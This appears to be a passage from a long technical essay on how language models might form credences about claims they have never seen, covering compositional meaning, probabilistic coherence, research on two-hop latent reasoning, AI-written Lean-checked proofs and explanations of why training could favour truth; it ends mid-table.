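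The truth conditions of a sentence are the circumstances in which it would be true, and its truth value is whether it is true. Combining the meanings of the words gives the truth conditions. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" and "The girl loves John" knows that the two sentences describe the same attitude with the roles swapped, but may not know whether either sentence is true.

The difference is easy to see if we write a credence as a sum over possible states of the world. For a sentence *S*,

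cr(*S*) = Σ P(*w*), summed over every state *w* in which *S* is true.

Composition determines which states to include in the sum, but not P(*w*), the probability of each state. Those probabilities matter except in special cases. For example, "If it rained, it rained" is true in every state, so its credence should be 1 whatever the probabilities are.

Composition also limits which credences are consistent with each other. Every brown cow is a cow, so the claim that an animal is a brown cow shouldn't get more credence than the claim that it is a cow. If two claims have credences of 0.7 and 0.6, the credence that both are true must lie between 0.3 and 0.6. Checking these limits can show that a model's credences are inconsistent, but a model can satisfy all of them and still be wrong about nearly everything.

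Take the claim "The third person to board the first number 12 bus in Leeds on 4 March 2019 was left-handed." Suppose that nobody recorded anything about this passenger and that one bus passenger in ten is left-handed. A model that interprets the sentence perfectly could explain what "third" and "first" refer to, translate the claim into logic, and describe exactly what a witness would have had to check. None of this is evidence about whether the passenger was left-handed, so the best credence is still the base rate, 0.1.

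We can use the Brier score, where lower is better, to separate errors caused by misunderstanding a claim from those caused by missing information. Over many claims like the one about the bus, a model that confused "left-handed" with "right-handed" and answered 0.9 would score 0.73. A model that ignored the content and always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. A model that understood the claim and knew the base rate would score 0.09. Understanding English better wouldn't lower that last score, because the model would need information about the individual passengers.

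A model has to learn the base rate of left-handedness from its corpus, but composition lets it apply that rate to the right claims. If the sentence were about a bus hired by a club for left-handed people, a model that took in the whole sentence would raise its credence to nearly 1. If the sentence said that the passenger was *not* left-handed, the credence would rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Compositional generalization therefore explains how a model can connect what it has learned to a claim it has never seen, and why changing one word should change its credence, but not how the model learned anything true in the first place.

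A model can also favour a true claim without interpreting it properly. Lehmann and colleagues' models often relied on fame when comparing rivers. A model that always names the more famous river will often be right about which is longer, but it will give the same answer when asked which is shorter. Correct answers are therefore weak evidence of understanding unless the test also includes questions that rearrange or reverse the claim.

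A model that understands "older" will treat the claim that Lawton was older than Foch as a comparison of two birth dates, in which the person with the earlier date is older. It will also treat the reverse claim as incompatible with this one. If it can't produce either date and has no other clue, its credence should be about 0.5, however well it understands the question.

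## Deriving a new truth from facts learned separately

A model that can state the birth years of Lawton and Foch has all the information it needs to judge that Lawton was older. But it may have learned the two years from different documents and never seen them together. In that case, it has to compare the years itself to assign a sensible credence to the claim.

### The least credence an entailed claim can have

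Suppose the model gives 0.9 to the claim that Lawton was born in 1919 and 0.8 to the claim that Foch was born in 1924. The comparison can be false only if at least one of those claims is false. The chance of that is at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the comparison must have a credence of at least 0.7. In general, if a claim *C* follows from *n* premises with credences *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

cr(*C*) ≥ 1 − (1 − *p*₁) − (1 − *p*₂) − … − (1 − *p*ₙ).

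The right credence is often well above this minimum. Lawton would still have been older if he had been born in 1920, so a model should give that conclusion a credence near 1 when its only uncertainty is whether each date is off by a year.

A credence below the minimum leads to bets that are bound to lose. In this example, a ticket pays £1 if a claim is true, and a model will buy or sell a ticket on any claim at a price equal to its credence. The model gives the birth years 0.9 and 0.8 as before, but the comparison only 0.5. A trader sells it the two birth-year tickets for £1.70 in total and buys the comparison ticket from it for 50p, which leaves the model £1.20 down. If both birth years are right, the model collects £2 but owes £1 on the comparison. Otherwise, it collects at most £1. So it loses at least 20p whatever the facts are, which is the gap between 0.5 and the minimum of 0.7.

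The minimum falls as premises accumulate. Thirty premises at 0.99 each guarantee only 0.7, and a hundred guarantee nothing.

### Uncertainty about what follows from what

No person or program can be fully coherent, because coherence requires anyone certain of a set of axioms to give every theorem that follows from them a credence of 1, even before it is proved. The statistician L. J. Savage noted in 1967 that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to be fully coherent, even if the computation cost more than the bet was worth.

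The demand is impossible to meet for arithmetic, because no program can tell every provable statement from every refutable one. Simpler logics have a method, but it can take too long. For example, one can check whether 300 yes-or-no claims are consistent with a list of logical conditions by trying every combination of true and false, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

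Computer scientists call this the satisfiability problem. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI proved in October 2026 that it can be solved faster than many researchers had assumed. The exponential-time hypothesis, from 1999, was that even when each condition involves only three claims, the worst cases take time of at least 2 to the power *cn*, for *n* claims and some fixed *c* above zero. The new method beats that bound for every *c*, but its time still grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. Whether any method's time grows only as a fixed power of *n* is the question of whether P equals NP.

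Ian Hacking proposed a more forgiving standard in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967). He treated something as possible for a person until that person works out that it is not. So someone can be sure of a premise, and sure that it implies a conclusion, but still doubt the conclusion because they have not yet combined the two. On this standard, the minimum of 0.7 applies only to a reasoner who has noticed that the comparison follows from the birth years. The standard seems right as a description of people, but it gives little guidance about what credence to have before noticing the implication.

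*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that keeps revising its probabilities for logical and mathematical statements, and judges it by bets like the ones above. No trader using a reasonably fast strategy should be able to make unlimited profits by betting at the algorithm's probabilities while risking only a limited amount of money. An algorithm that meets this requirement will give every provable statement a probability that approaches 1, though at any given moment some of its probabilities will be incoherent. If no fast strategy can predict the digits of π, the algorithm will eventually learn to give each possible value of a distant digit a probability of about 0.1 until it has had time to compute that digit. The algorithm is far too slow to use, but it shows that some ways of being uncertain about a claim are better than others, even when the claim's truth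 or falsity already follows from logic.

Mathematicians often have such credences. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says that he was 97% confident that P does not equal NP, and dropped to 95% when the exponential-time hypothesis was refuted. The hypothesis implies that P does not equal NP, so its refutation removed one way for that claim to be true. His odds fell from about 32 to 1 to 19 to 1, as if the refutation were 1.7 times as likely if P equals NP as if it does not. He later returned to 96%, for reasons discussed below.

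### Joining two facts in one pass

A language model that answers immediately is a very limited reasoner, because the network does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Two-hop questions test what it can do within that limit. Take "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" The model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge, and the question does not name him. If the model is unsure of the bridge, its credence in an answer should be a weighted sum over the candidates:

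cr(answer) = Σ P(bridge) × P(answer | bridge).

With 0.9 for Lennon and 0.95 for Ono given Lennon, the answer "Yoko Ono" should get at least 0.855.

Recall can depend on the direction of the question. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2023. They asked GPT-4, a leading model at the time, about many celebrities and their parents. Given the celebrity, it named the parent correctly 79% of the time (for example, Tom Cruise's mother), but given the parent, it named the celebrity correctly only 33% of the time (for example, Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son). This gap could reflect the training data, since people write about Cruise's mother far more often than about Pfeiffer's son, so the researchers also trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B". When asked about B, the models assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. They could reverse a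 statement placed in the prompt, so they had trouble with recall rather than with the one-step inference from "A is B" to "B is A".

Balesni and colleagues wrote 693 chains of facts about invented characters, in which one character is married to another, who was born in a certain city. To help their models learn to answer two-hop questions, they included the two-hop question and its answer along with the separate facts in the training data for 450 chains. For the other 243, the training data included only the separate facts. The models recalled these facts perfectly and answered the 243 new questions well with a chain of thought, but their immediate answers were no better than chance. In the two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the right city was about as improbable as a city taken from another question, so learning both premises had not raised these models' credence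 in the conclusion.

Models could often combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that Python is the favourite programming language of an invented person called Kevin, a model could name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. Models could also combine two invented facts if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

On real facts, results depend heavily on the type of bridge. Yang and colleagues put 7,232 questions to 41 models, excluding questions like the one about Scarlett Johansson and the Olympics. They counted only cases where a model could answer both halves separately. The best models combined the halves over 80% of the time when the bridge was a country, but only about 6% when it was a year. The 80% figure is less certain because only 166 of the questions had a country as the bridge. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller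 ones when answering immediately, but substantially better when using a chain of thought.

Newer models can handle numbers as bridges. The questions on which Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% and Claude Opus 4 scored 31% mostly run through an age, a year or an atomic number, and the much older GPT-4 managed 9.7%. Three-hop questions are harder. One asks for the birth year of the Best Actress winner for a film released in 1900 plus the atomic number of gold. Gold is element 79, Sally Field won for a 1979 film, and she was born in 1946. Gemini 3 Pro got that one right and scored 34% on such questions overall, compared with 7% for Opus 4. No model did much better than chance on four hops. (Google provides no way to turn off Gemini's written reasoning, so there is a small chance that some of its answers involved reasoning that the testers could not see.)

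Part of this ability depends on how much computation the model can do before it answers. The two models scored 60% and 31% when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, and 46% and 17% without them. The numbers carry no information about the answer, but the network does extra computation at each one, which it can apparently use.

It also matters whether the model has to look the facts up in sequence. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao asked whether models would be able by 2026 to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death without writing out any reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both gave the right answer, 168, in all 128 attempts. Gao's harder question was which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The model needs the sum, 82, before it can look up the element, lead. Opus 4.5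 failed every time, and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in about 80% of attempts with the extra numbers and 20% without them.

Comparing Lawton's birth year with Foch's resembles the first of Gao's questions. The network can retrieve both years in parallel and then needs only a simple operation. Poor results on chains of facts are therefore weak evidence that models cannot derive such comparisons.

Small models may fail to combine facts even when the prompt supplies all of them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained base models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion or more tokens. The test prompt gave three people's birth years, then said, for example, that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, and the model had to complete "Bob was born in the year of". Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%. The largest transformers scored about 50%, and most of their advantage over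 guessing disappeared when 500 unrelated tokens surrounded the facts. Allen-Zhu suggests including reasoning examples early in training, because later training tends to sharpen skills a model already has.

### A correct answer without the bridge

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without finding the bridge, the intermediate answer that connects the two hops. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked for the bridge in Llama 3 3B by translating each layer's activations into the closest words. When the model translated an English word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite was clearly visible partway through the layers. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director was not detectable, even when the answer was correct.

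Khandelwal and Pavlick found that models took this direct route more often when getting from question to answer required roughly the same shift in the model's internal space for every item. For example, a film's title may suggest its era, which in turn suggests when its director was born. If that is what happens, the model is treating a claim that its facts entail as one they merely support. It can do well on average, but its credence will not respond properly if it learns that somebody else directed the film. The route was only weakly related to accuracy, so we can't tell from a high score which route a model used.

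In the same study, the share of combined tasks that models failed after solving all the parts fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest. The last increase in size, from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters, brought no improvement.

### Why a fact may need two copies

Each layer of a transformer works on the output of the layer below. If the lower layers identify Lennon, only the upper layers are left to find his spouse, and they can't do so if that fact is stored only in the lower layers. A standard transformer therefore needs one copy of the fact in its lower layers, for direct questions about Lennon, and another in its upper layers, for questions that require identifying him first.

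The evidence for this comes mostly from small models trained on invented facts. Boshi Wang and colleagues (2024) kept training transformers long after they had fit their training examples, because models sometimes begin to generalize only then, a phenomenon called grokking. The models learned to answer new two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, but only when both facts had appeared in two-hop examples during training. They could compare two entities even when they had seen the relevant facts only in isolation, as one would expect if the network can look up both values in the same layers.

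Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that the problem lies with the second fact. They trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 invented facts and on two-hop examples that used 95% of those facts. The table compares its success on new two-hop questions with that of a "looped" version, which runs the same four layers twice. For the last column, they trained the looped model on ordinary sentences based on Wikidata, a public database of facts.

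| Facts that had featured in two-hop examples | Standard model | Looped model, invented facts | Looped model, Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second only | Good after long training | 97% | 98% |
| First only | Near chance | 97% | 79% |
| Neither | Near chance | 84% | 66% |

The standard model found the bridge in all four cases but lacked a way to use it. For a question about a single fact, the lower layers had already produced the answer by layer 5, and a simple linear formula could reproduce nearly everything the upper layers did afterwards. So training on single facts teaches the upper layers only to pass an answer along. They learn to look up a fact only if it serves as the second step in a two-hop example. The looped model avoids the problem because its second pass uses the same layers and stored facts as its first.

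Changing the training data can also solve the problem. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) kept a standard design but showed the model every fact a second time, with a meaningless token in front to put the fact where the second step of a two-hop question would be. The model then learned to combine facts that had never appeared in a two-hop example. The method failed when they repeated only these facts and not the ones from the two-hop examples, or when they left out two-hop examples entirely. The model apparently had to be trained on both groups of facts in the same format to treat them alike.

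Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, designed a family of looped models called Baton. After the first pass, a Baton model converts its best guess at the bridge into the code the network uses when that entity's name appears in text. The second pass reads this code and can answer as though the question had named the bridge. The network then needs only one copy of each fact. Zhang and Chen divided 1,000 invented entities into two groups and used only the first group in two-hop examples. On two-hop questions about the second group, an ordinary eight-layer transformer never got more than 1.2% right, while the best Baton versions reached nearly 100%.

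The conversion was essential. When Zhang and Chen passed the bridge on as a raw internal state instead, accuracy stayed at or below 3%, even though the model had identified the right bridge for at least 99.9% of the questions. This may explain why Balesni and colleagues failed to repair two-hop reasoning by training the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones. The second facts were in the right place, but the higher layers may have been unable to use the bridge in the form in which it arrived.

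Baton's near-perfect scores depend on training the model only on the final answer to each question, whereas language models learn to predict every token. Under ordinary next-token training, the most robust version peaked at 78% on average and then declined to 49%. It lost the ability to take the second step, for reasons Zhang and Chen do not know, although at the end it could still recall both facts and nearly always found the bridge.

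Large pretrained models seem to have a similar problem with layers. Venuto and Venuto describe experiments in which Eden Biran and colleagues copied activations from a later layer of a model back into an earlier one, which gave the model another chance to use the bridge. This corrected the model's answers to up to 66% of the questions it had previously failed. The need for a second copy of a fact would also explain why Balesni and colleagues' models could use a real fact about Python but not an invented one, if ordinary text had already taught them to use the real one as a second step. Countries may work better than years as bridges for the same reason, since people often write phrases like "the capital of the country where she was born", but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

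### Conclusions from scattered examples

Some unseen truths have to be inferred from many small pieces of evidence rather than from a pair of facts. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained models on the distances between known cities and an unknown one called City 50337. Each training example gave one distance. One distance places the city on a circle, a second narrows it to two points, and a third usually decides between them. The models could often say that the city was Paris, and could answer questions about its country or its food, without a chain of thought or any of the distances in the prompt.

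They had similar success with coins. Suppose a model's training text reports 20 tosses in 20 separate documents, 16 of them heads. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time makes this result more probable than a fair coin does by a factor of

(0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴) / 0.5²⁰ ≈ 47.

If the two kinds of coin were equally likely beforehand, a perfect reasoner would now assign a probability of 0.98 to the coin being biased. Next-token training pushes a model to give heads a probability of 0.8, but that alone does not require the model to assign any credence to the sentence "This coin is biased." Treutlein and colleagues found that models trained only on individual tosses could nevertheless say whether a coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

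Models can also use general statements to make particular predictions. A model asked to write a weather report for London in 2050 would give the temperatures of the 2020s if it only imitated past reports, but higher ones if it also drew on scientific papers about climate change. In simplified versions of this conflict between examples and general statements, models moved towards the general statements. Researchers trained a model on conversations in which an assistant always refused to give medical advice, along with statements that it should give such advice in certain circumstances. The statements raised the probability of advice in those circumstances, and shared keywords could not explain the change.

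These shifts were consistent but small, and they grew surprisingly little between models of 330 million and 175 billion parameters. They also seem smaller than a perfect reasoner's would be. When some general statements in the training data match the examples there, the other statements become more credible, but adding matching statements made less difference than one would expect. The experiments don't show whether the model infers the consequence while answering, by combining the statement with the question, or whether training had already encoded it in the parameters.

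### Writing the steps down

A chain of thought removes the need for a second copy of each fact, because once the model has written down Lennon's name, it only has to answer an ordinary question about his spouse. This is presumably why Balesni and colleagues' models could combine invented facts when they reasoned in writing but not when they answered immediately, and why the type of bridge had much less effect on Yang and colleagues' models when they reasoned in writing. Baton does much the same thing as a chain of thought, but inside the network.

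Written reasoning does not remove every failure. Khandelwal and Pavlick compared reasoning models with ordinary models of the same generation on four tasks. With reasoning, the share of combined questions that DeepSeek's models failed after solving the parts fell from 41% to 31%. For OpenAI's models, the share was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini. These models are now old, and the two OpenAI models may differ in other ways, so the figures are better evidence that reasoning helps than of how much it helps today.

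Writing down a step can also make a model too confident. Suppose it assigns 0.6 to one person having directed a film and 0.4 to another. It writes down the first person's name, then assigns 0.95 to a year of birth for that person. If it reports 0.95 as its credence that the film's director was born that year, it leaves out the 0.4 probability that the other person directed the film. The weighted sum over bridges gives 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, assuming the second person was born in a different year. One remedy is to have the model reason from the start many times. About 40 chains in 100 should then name the second person, and the share of chains that end in each answer will reflect the uncertainty about the director.

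Writing out an argument can bring a model's credence in a true conclusion close to 1, even when its immediate answer would be no better than chance. But a longer argument is more likely to contain a wrong step. If each of 10,000 steps independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 1 in 22,000.

### Proving VP ≠ VNP

Mathematical proofs can be that long, so a model that writes one needs a way to check it. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s.

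The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For the table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both combine products that take one number from each row and each column, but the determinant subtracts half of them while the permanent adds them all. A table with *n* rows has *n*! such products, but the minus signs allow a shortcut for the determinant. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, a program can compute it with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of *n*. Roughly, VP is the class of formulas for which this is possible. VNP contains all of VP and also contains the permanent, and the two classes differ if and only if the permanent has no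 such shortcut.

Anthropic's proof establishes that computing the permanent takes at least

2^(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3))

additions and multiplications for large *n*, where *c* is some positive constant. A fixed power of *n*, such as *n*⁵, equals 2^(5 log *n*). Since (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log *n*, no fixed power of *n* is enough. OpenAI's proof, released later the same day, has an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3, which gives a slightly weaker result but still settles the conjecture. Aaronson notes that the two proofs appear to use similar techniques. The result is also what brought his credence that P does not equal NP back up to 96%. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of that claim and supports it without implying it.

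Experts had conjectured for decades that VP ≠ VNP, so a model could have seen the claim and given it a high credence by following them. The specific minimum with the exponent 4/3 is a much better example of an unseen proposition, because there is no sign that anyone had stated it before. The axioms had always entailed it, but no one could have seen that just by reading them. The Chinese journalist 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that an internal research version of Anthropic's Claude found the proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

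The Lean check justifies more credence in the conclusion. Without it, a reader could be no more confident in the result than in a long series of steps, any of which a model might have got wrong. Lean tests each step against fixed rules, so the model's reliability no longer matters. Aaronson says that this certifies the proofs considerably beyond what a journal would normally require. People can check the argument instead when it is short enough. On the same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for a classic problem about networks. The main ideas came from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the three researchers verified and simplified the argument themselves.

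A person still has to read the formal statement at the top of a Lean proof to confirm exactly what was proved. In OpenAI's refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, for example, the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the accompanying paper, according to Computational Complexity. Both bounds refute the hypothesis, but only the weaker one has been checked by computer, so the stronger one still depends on the written argument.

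## Why training on text might favour the true over the false

Most claims people put to a model come without a proof, and next-token training rewards a model for predicting what people write, true or not. If models still favour true claims over false ones when nobody has written either down, something about the text or the training must explain it.

Popular errors in the training text can lead a model to favour the false. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on subjects where many people hold false beliefs, such as whether blood type affects personality. They found that larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, presumably because a model that predicts text better also predicts myths better. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) reports that later work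 found truthfulness rises again beyond a certain size. Researchers have offered several explanations of how a model could come to favour the truth, and more than one may be right.

### Pooling many people's answers

Evans argued in 2024 that a model giving an immediate answer has usually not weighed the evidence. When asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is false, GPT-3.5 answered "No" at once, and it had surely not gone through the proof. Evans suggested, partly as speculation, that such an answer pools the answers in many documents. Documents count for more if they are relevant to the question and if they resemble the sources that later training rewarded as truthful. Roughly,

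support for an answer = Σ relevance × reliability, summed over the documents that give it.

No model stores its documents and counts votes, so the formula describes the result rather than the computation.

The most common answer to a question can be right even when most answers are wrong. Suppose 100 people write about a question. Twenty give the right answer, and the other 80 are spread evenly over 40 wrong answers, two people to each. A model that matches these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.2, ten times that of any wrong answer. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the right answer to 0.71, and as the temperature approaches 0, that probability approaches 1.

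*Transcendence* (2024) proves that sampling at low temperature amounts to a majority vote, and demonstrates the effect in chess. A model trained only on games by weaker players played better than any of them, but only at low temperatures. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, put the improvement at about 500 rating points, from 1000 to 1500. They also tested voting on facts by training GPT-2 on paragraphs about fictional entities. The paragraphs came from 100 simulated authors, each of whom knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. The model's most probable answer was right more than 80% of the time. At temperature 1, accuracy stayed close to 20%.

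The model's top choice was usually right, but it gave the right answer a probability of only about 0.2. For answers that are right 80% of the time, a credence of 0.2 has a Brier score of 0.52, which is worse than the 0.16 for a credence of 0.8. Pooling can therefore improve a model's choice of answer while leaving its probabilities far too low.

Voting fails when people make the same mistake. If the 80 wrong writers all repeated one myth, it would outvote the truth 80 to 20, and lowering the temperature would make the model produce the myth even more often. Evans accepts that pooling cannot correct errors that nearly everyone shares.

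Text is more accurate when people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 30% of the time, and a cryptographer is the reverse. If each writes four fifths of the text in their own field, the combined text is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time. Each author averages only 60% across the two fields, and the combined text would do no better if both wrote equally about each field. In another experiment by Abreu and colleagues, each simulated author knew 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote more often about those. With enough authors, the model became almost perfectly accurate. The wrong answers still seem to have been random, though, so this is weak evidence about myths that many people share.

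Evans's account also depends on models discounting unreliable sources, and several experiments suggest that they often don't. *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* describes models trained on documents that made a false claim, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres in 2024, but labelled it as false. The models tended to believe such claims anyway, even when the documents attributed them to a debunked conspiracy website. Adding specific corrections, such as the name of the real winner, reduced the average rate of belief only to 39.9%.

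The effect described in *Negation Neglect* may also occur naturally with retracted scientific papers. In rough early tests, models sometimes repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about its subject, even though they said it had been retracted when asked about the paper itself. The researchers did not pursue this because the training text may also contain copies without the retraction notice.

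*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports something similar for invented documents. A Llama model rated many of them as very likely machine-written, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. Models also have trouble discounting unreliable sources in the prompt. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model consistently preferred a reliable source to an unreliable one that contradicted it, even when told to ignore the unreliable one. Models that reasoned in writing did better, but they often identified a source as dubious and then gradually stopped taking this into account.

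Most of these experiments added a batch of unusual documents to a finished model, which is different from learning about sources over trillions of tokens. They don't rule out that ordinary training teaches a model to give more weight to good sources, but they make it hard to assume that it will.

### A truthful type of author

Joshi and colleagues propose that models learn to recognize truthful authors as a type, or "persona". Accurate writers on different subjects may share a formal style or agree on certain facts. A model can predict a text better if it infers what type of author wrote it, and it can then extend that type's habits to new subjects.

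Suppose half of all authors are reliable and get 90% of their statements right, while the other half get 40% right. Before reading anything, the best credence in an author's next statement is 0.65. If the author then makes two statements that the model knows to be true, the probability that the author is reliable rises to

(0.5 × 0.9²) / (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.4²) ≈ 0.84,

and the best credence in the next statement rises to about 0.82, whatever its subject.

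To test the hypothesis, the researchers further trained Alpaca, an early open assistant model, on true answers to four fifths of the TruthfulQA questions. They then tested it on the remaining questions, which required different facts. They also tried training it on false answers, and on ordinary questions from a trivia collection called TriviaQA. The table shows the percentage of answers that human judges rated as truthful.

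| Further training | Remaining TruthfulQA questions | Separate set of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers to TruthfulQA | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers to TruthfulQA | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Trivia questions | 15.2% | 45.3% |

Training Alpaca on true answers raised its TruthfulQA score, as judged by an automatic grader, from 39.0% to 74.4%. Training on trivia questions did not help, so practice at answering questions cannot explain the improvement. A probe could also predict, with up to about 70% accuracy, whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful before the model began writing it.

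However, Alpaca may have learned something shallower than truthfulness. Many TruthfulQA questions assume something false, so "no" is often the right answer, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such patterns predict whether an answer is true. It used a simple classifier based on six features of the answer alone: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average token length and how varied its vocabulary is. The classifier correctly labelled 68.9% of answers as true or false, where guessing would give 50%. Without the count of negations, its accuracy was 62.5%.

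The classifier's result is for a version of TruthfulQA with two options per question. Lin and colleagues released it in 2025, after Turner and Kurzeja found that the original multiple-choice version could be gamed in other ways, such as by ruling out options that paraphrase each other. In a discussion of *Gaming TruthfulQA*, a critique of the older version, one of the benchmark's creators wrote that they would do various things differently if they were starting in 2025.

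Training on true answers may therefore have partly taught Alpaca to deny whatever a question assumes. The results on the separate set of misconceptions are consistent with this, because the rise there, from 54.2% to 59.4%, is well within the margin of error. The fall to 30.7% is outside that margin, so the experiment is better evidence that a model can learn a general habit of giving false answers than a habit of giving true ones. Repeating it on the 476 pairs that Namjoo and colleagues kept after removing the most revealing ones would be a useful check.

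Joshi and colleagues also trained a small model on equations by simulated authors. Each of four operation symbols had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers randomly chose one as the true meaning. Two authors nearly always used the true meanings, and a third nearly always used the false ones. Four more authors used only three of the symbols in the training data, and the model then had to predict how they would use the fourth. It predicted true answers for an author who had been truthful and false answers for one who had not. This pattern disappeared in a second corpus, where no group of authors was right about everything.

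The experiment shows that a model can extend an author's habits, but "true" was a random label, so the truthful authors differed from the rest only in agreeing with each other. A community that shared a false view of the world and a polished style would form a type just as well. Nobody has identified which features of real text mark the truthful type, and they may be little more than formality.

### True statements in each other's company

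In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suppose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. This offers an explanation that does not depend on style. After a page has called the moon landing a hoax, for example, a model can lower its loss by assigning a higher probability to the page also calling the Earth flat.

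They studied this in a transformer with a single layer. Each training text has four parts, such as "The capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality" and "British". In a fraction ρ of the texts both answers are correct, and in the rest both are random. If there are many possible answers, a model that works out which kind of text it is reading can lower its loss on the last part by

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

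bits. That is 1 bit when half the texts are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The network learns to detect truth by comparing the answer in the text with the one it learned in training. Given "The capital of France", it retrieves "Paris" and combines it with the answer in the text so that the two partly cancel if they match. A true statement therefore leaves smaller activations than a false one. Layer normalization then rescales the activations to a standard size, which magnifies whatever is left, including the retrieved answer to a second question. The model therefore gives that answer, such as "British", a higher probability after a true statement than after a false one. The rescaling also puts true and false statements on opposite sides of a flat boundary, so a simple probe can tell them apart. Researchers call the direction across this boundary a truth direction.

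The network has to memorize facts before it develops a truth direction. In a fuller version of the model, with 99% of the texts true, the network had memorized the facts after about 1,000 batches of training text, but the truth direction appeared only after about 7,500. Small transformers with more layers, trained on English sentences arranged in the same way, went through the same two stages. The researchers also looked for the effect in Llama 3 8B, where the correct ending of a factual statement was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after true ones. Shifting Llama's activations along its truth direction raised that probability again.

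The weakest part of the argument is the evidence that false statements cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each event as certain to have happened, certain not to have happened, or something in between. About 2.1% of the definite labels were negative, and two events from the same article were both negative about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels record whether an event happened, so a reporter who correctly writes that nobody resigned and no bank collapsed has described two negative events without saying anything false. The figures therefore show that denials cluster, which could happen even if every article were true.

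In the one-layer model, "truth" means only the answer that usually follows a subject in training. If most of a corpus repeated the myth that humans use ten per cent of their brains, the myth would count as true, and the same mechanism would lower the model's confidence in whatever followed a correction.

### Correct answers that follow one rule

People can get a sum wrong in many ways, but the right answers all follow from the same rules. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests whether this difference is enough to make a model prefer correct answers. The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and calculus, and each appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors are random, so 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* might be simplified to 2*x* + 11. In the other, the wrong solutions to all problems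 of a given type use the same false rule, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*.

Researchers usually test for such a preference by checking whether the correct answer is more probable than one wrong answer. This overstates the effect. Suppose a model has learned that half of the solutions are wrong but cannot predict which of 12 possible errors will appear. It gives the correct answer 0.5 and each error about 0.04. The correct answer wins every comparison, even though the model has only reproduced the frequencies in its corpus. Krestnikov therefore compares the correct answer with all the possible errors together:

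share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all possible errors).

A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many errors are possible.

In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share against random errors was 59.0%. That share would have been 77.6% if only the one error in the corpus had been counted, and the correct answer won 87.4% of pairwise comparisons. These two usual tests therefore exaggerated the correct answer's lead over chance three- to fourfold. The correct answer had no advantage over the coherent false rule.

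The 59.0% comes from problems in the training corpus, so it concerns which of two stated answers a model favours. The table also gives the correct answer's share for a larger corpus and for problems held out of training. Both results are more relevant to unseen propositions.

| Problems | Parameters | Random errors | One false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
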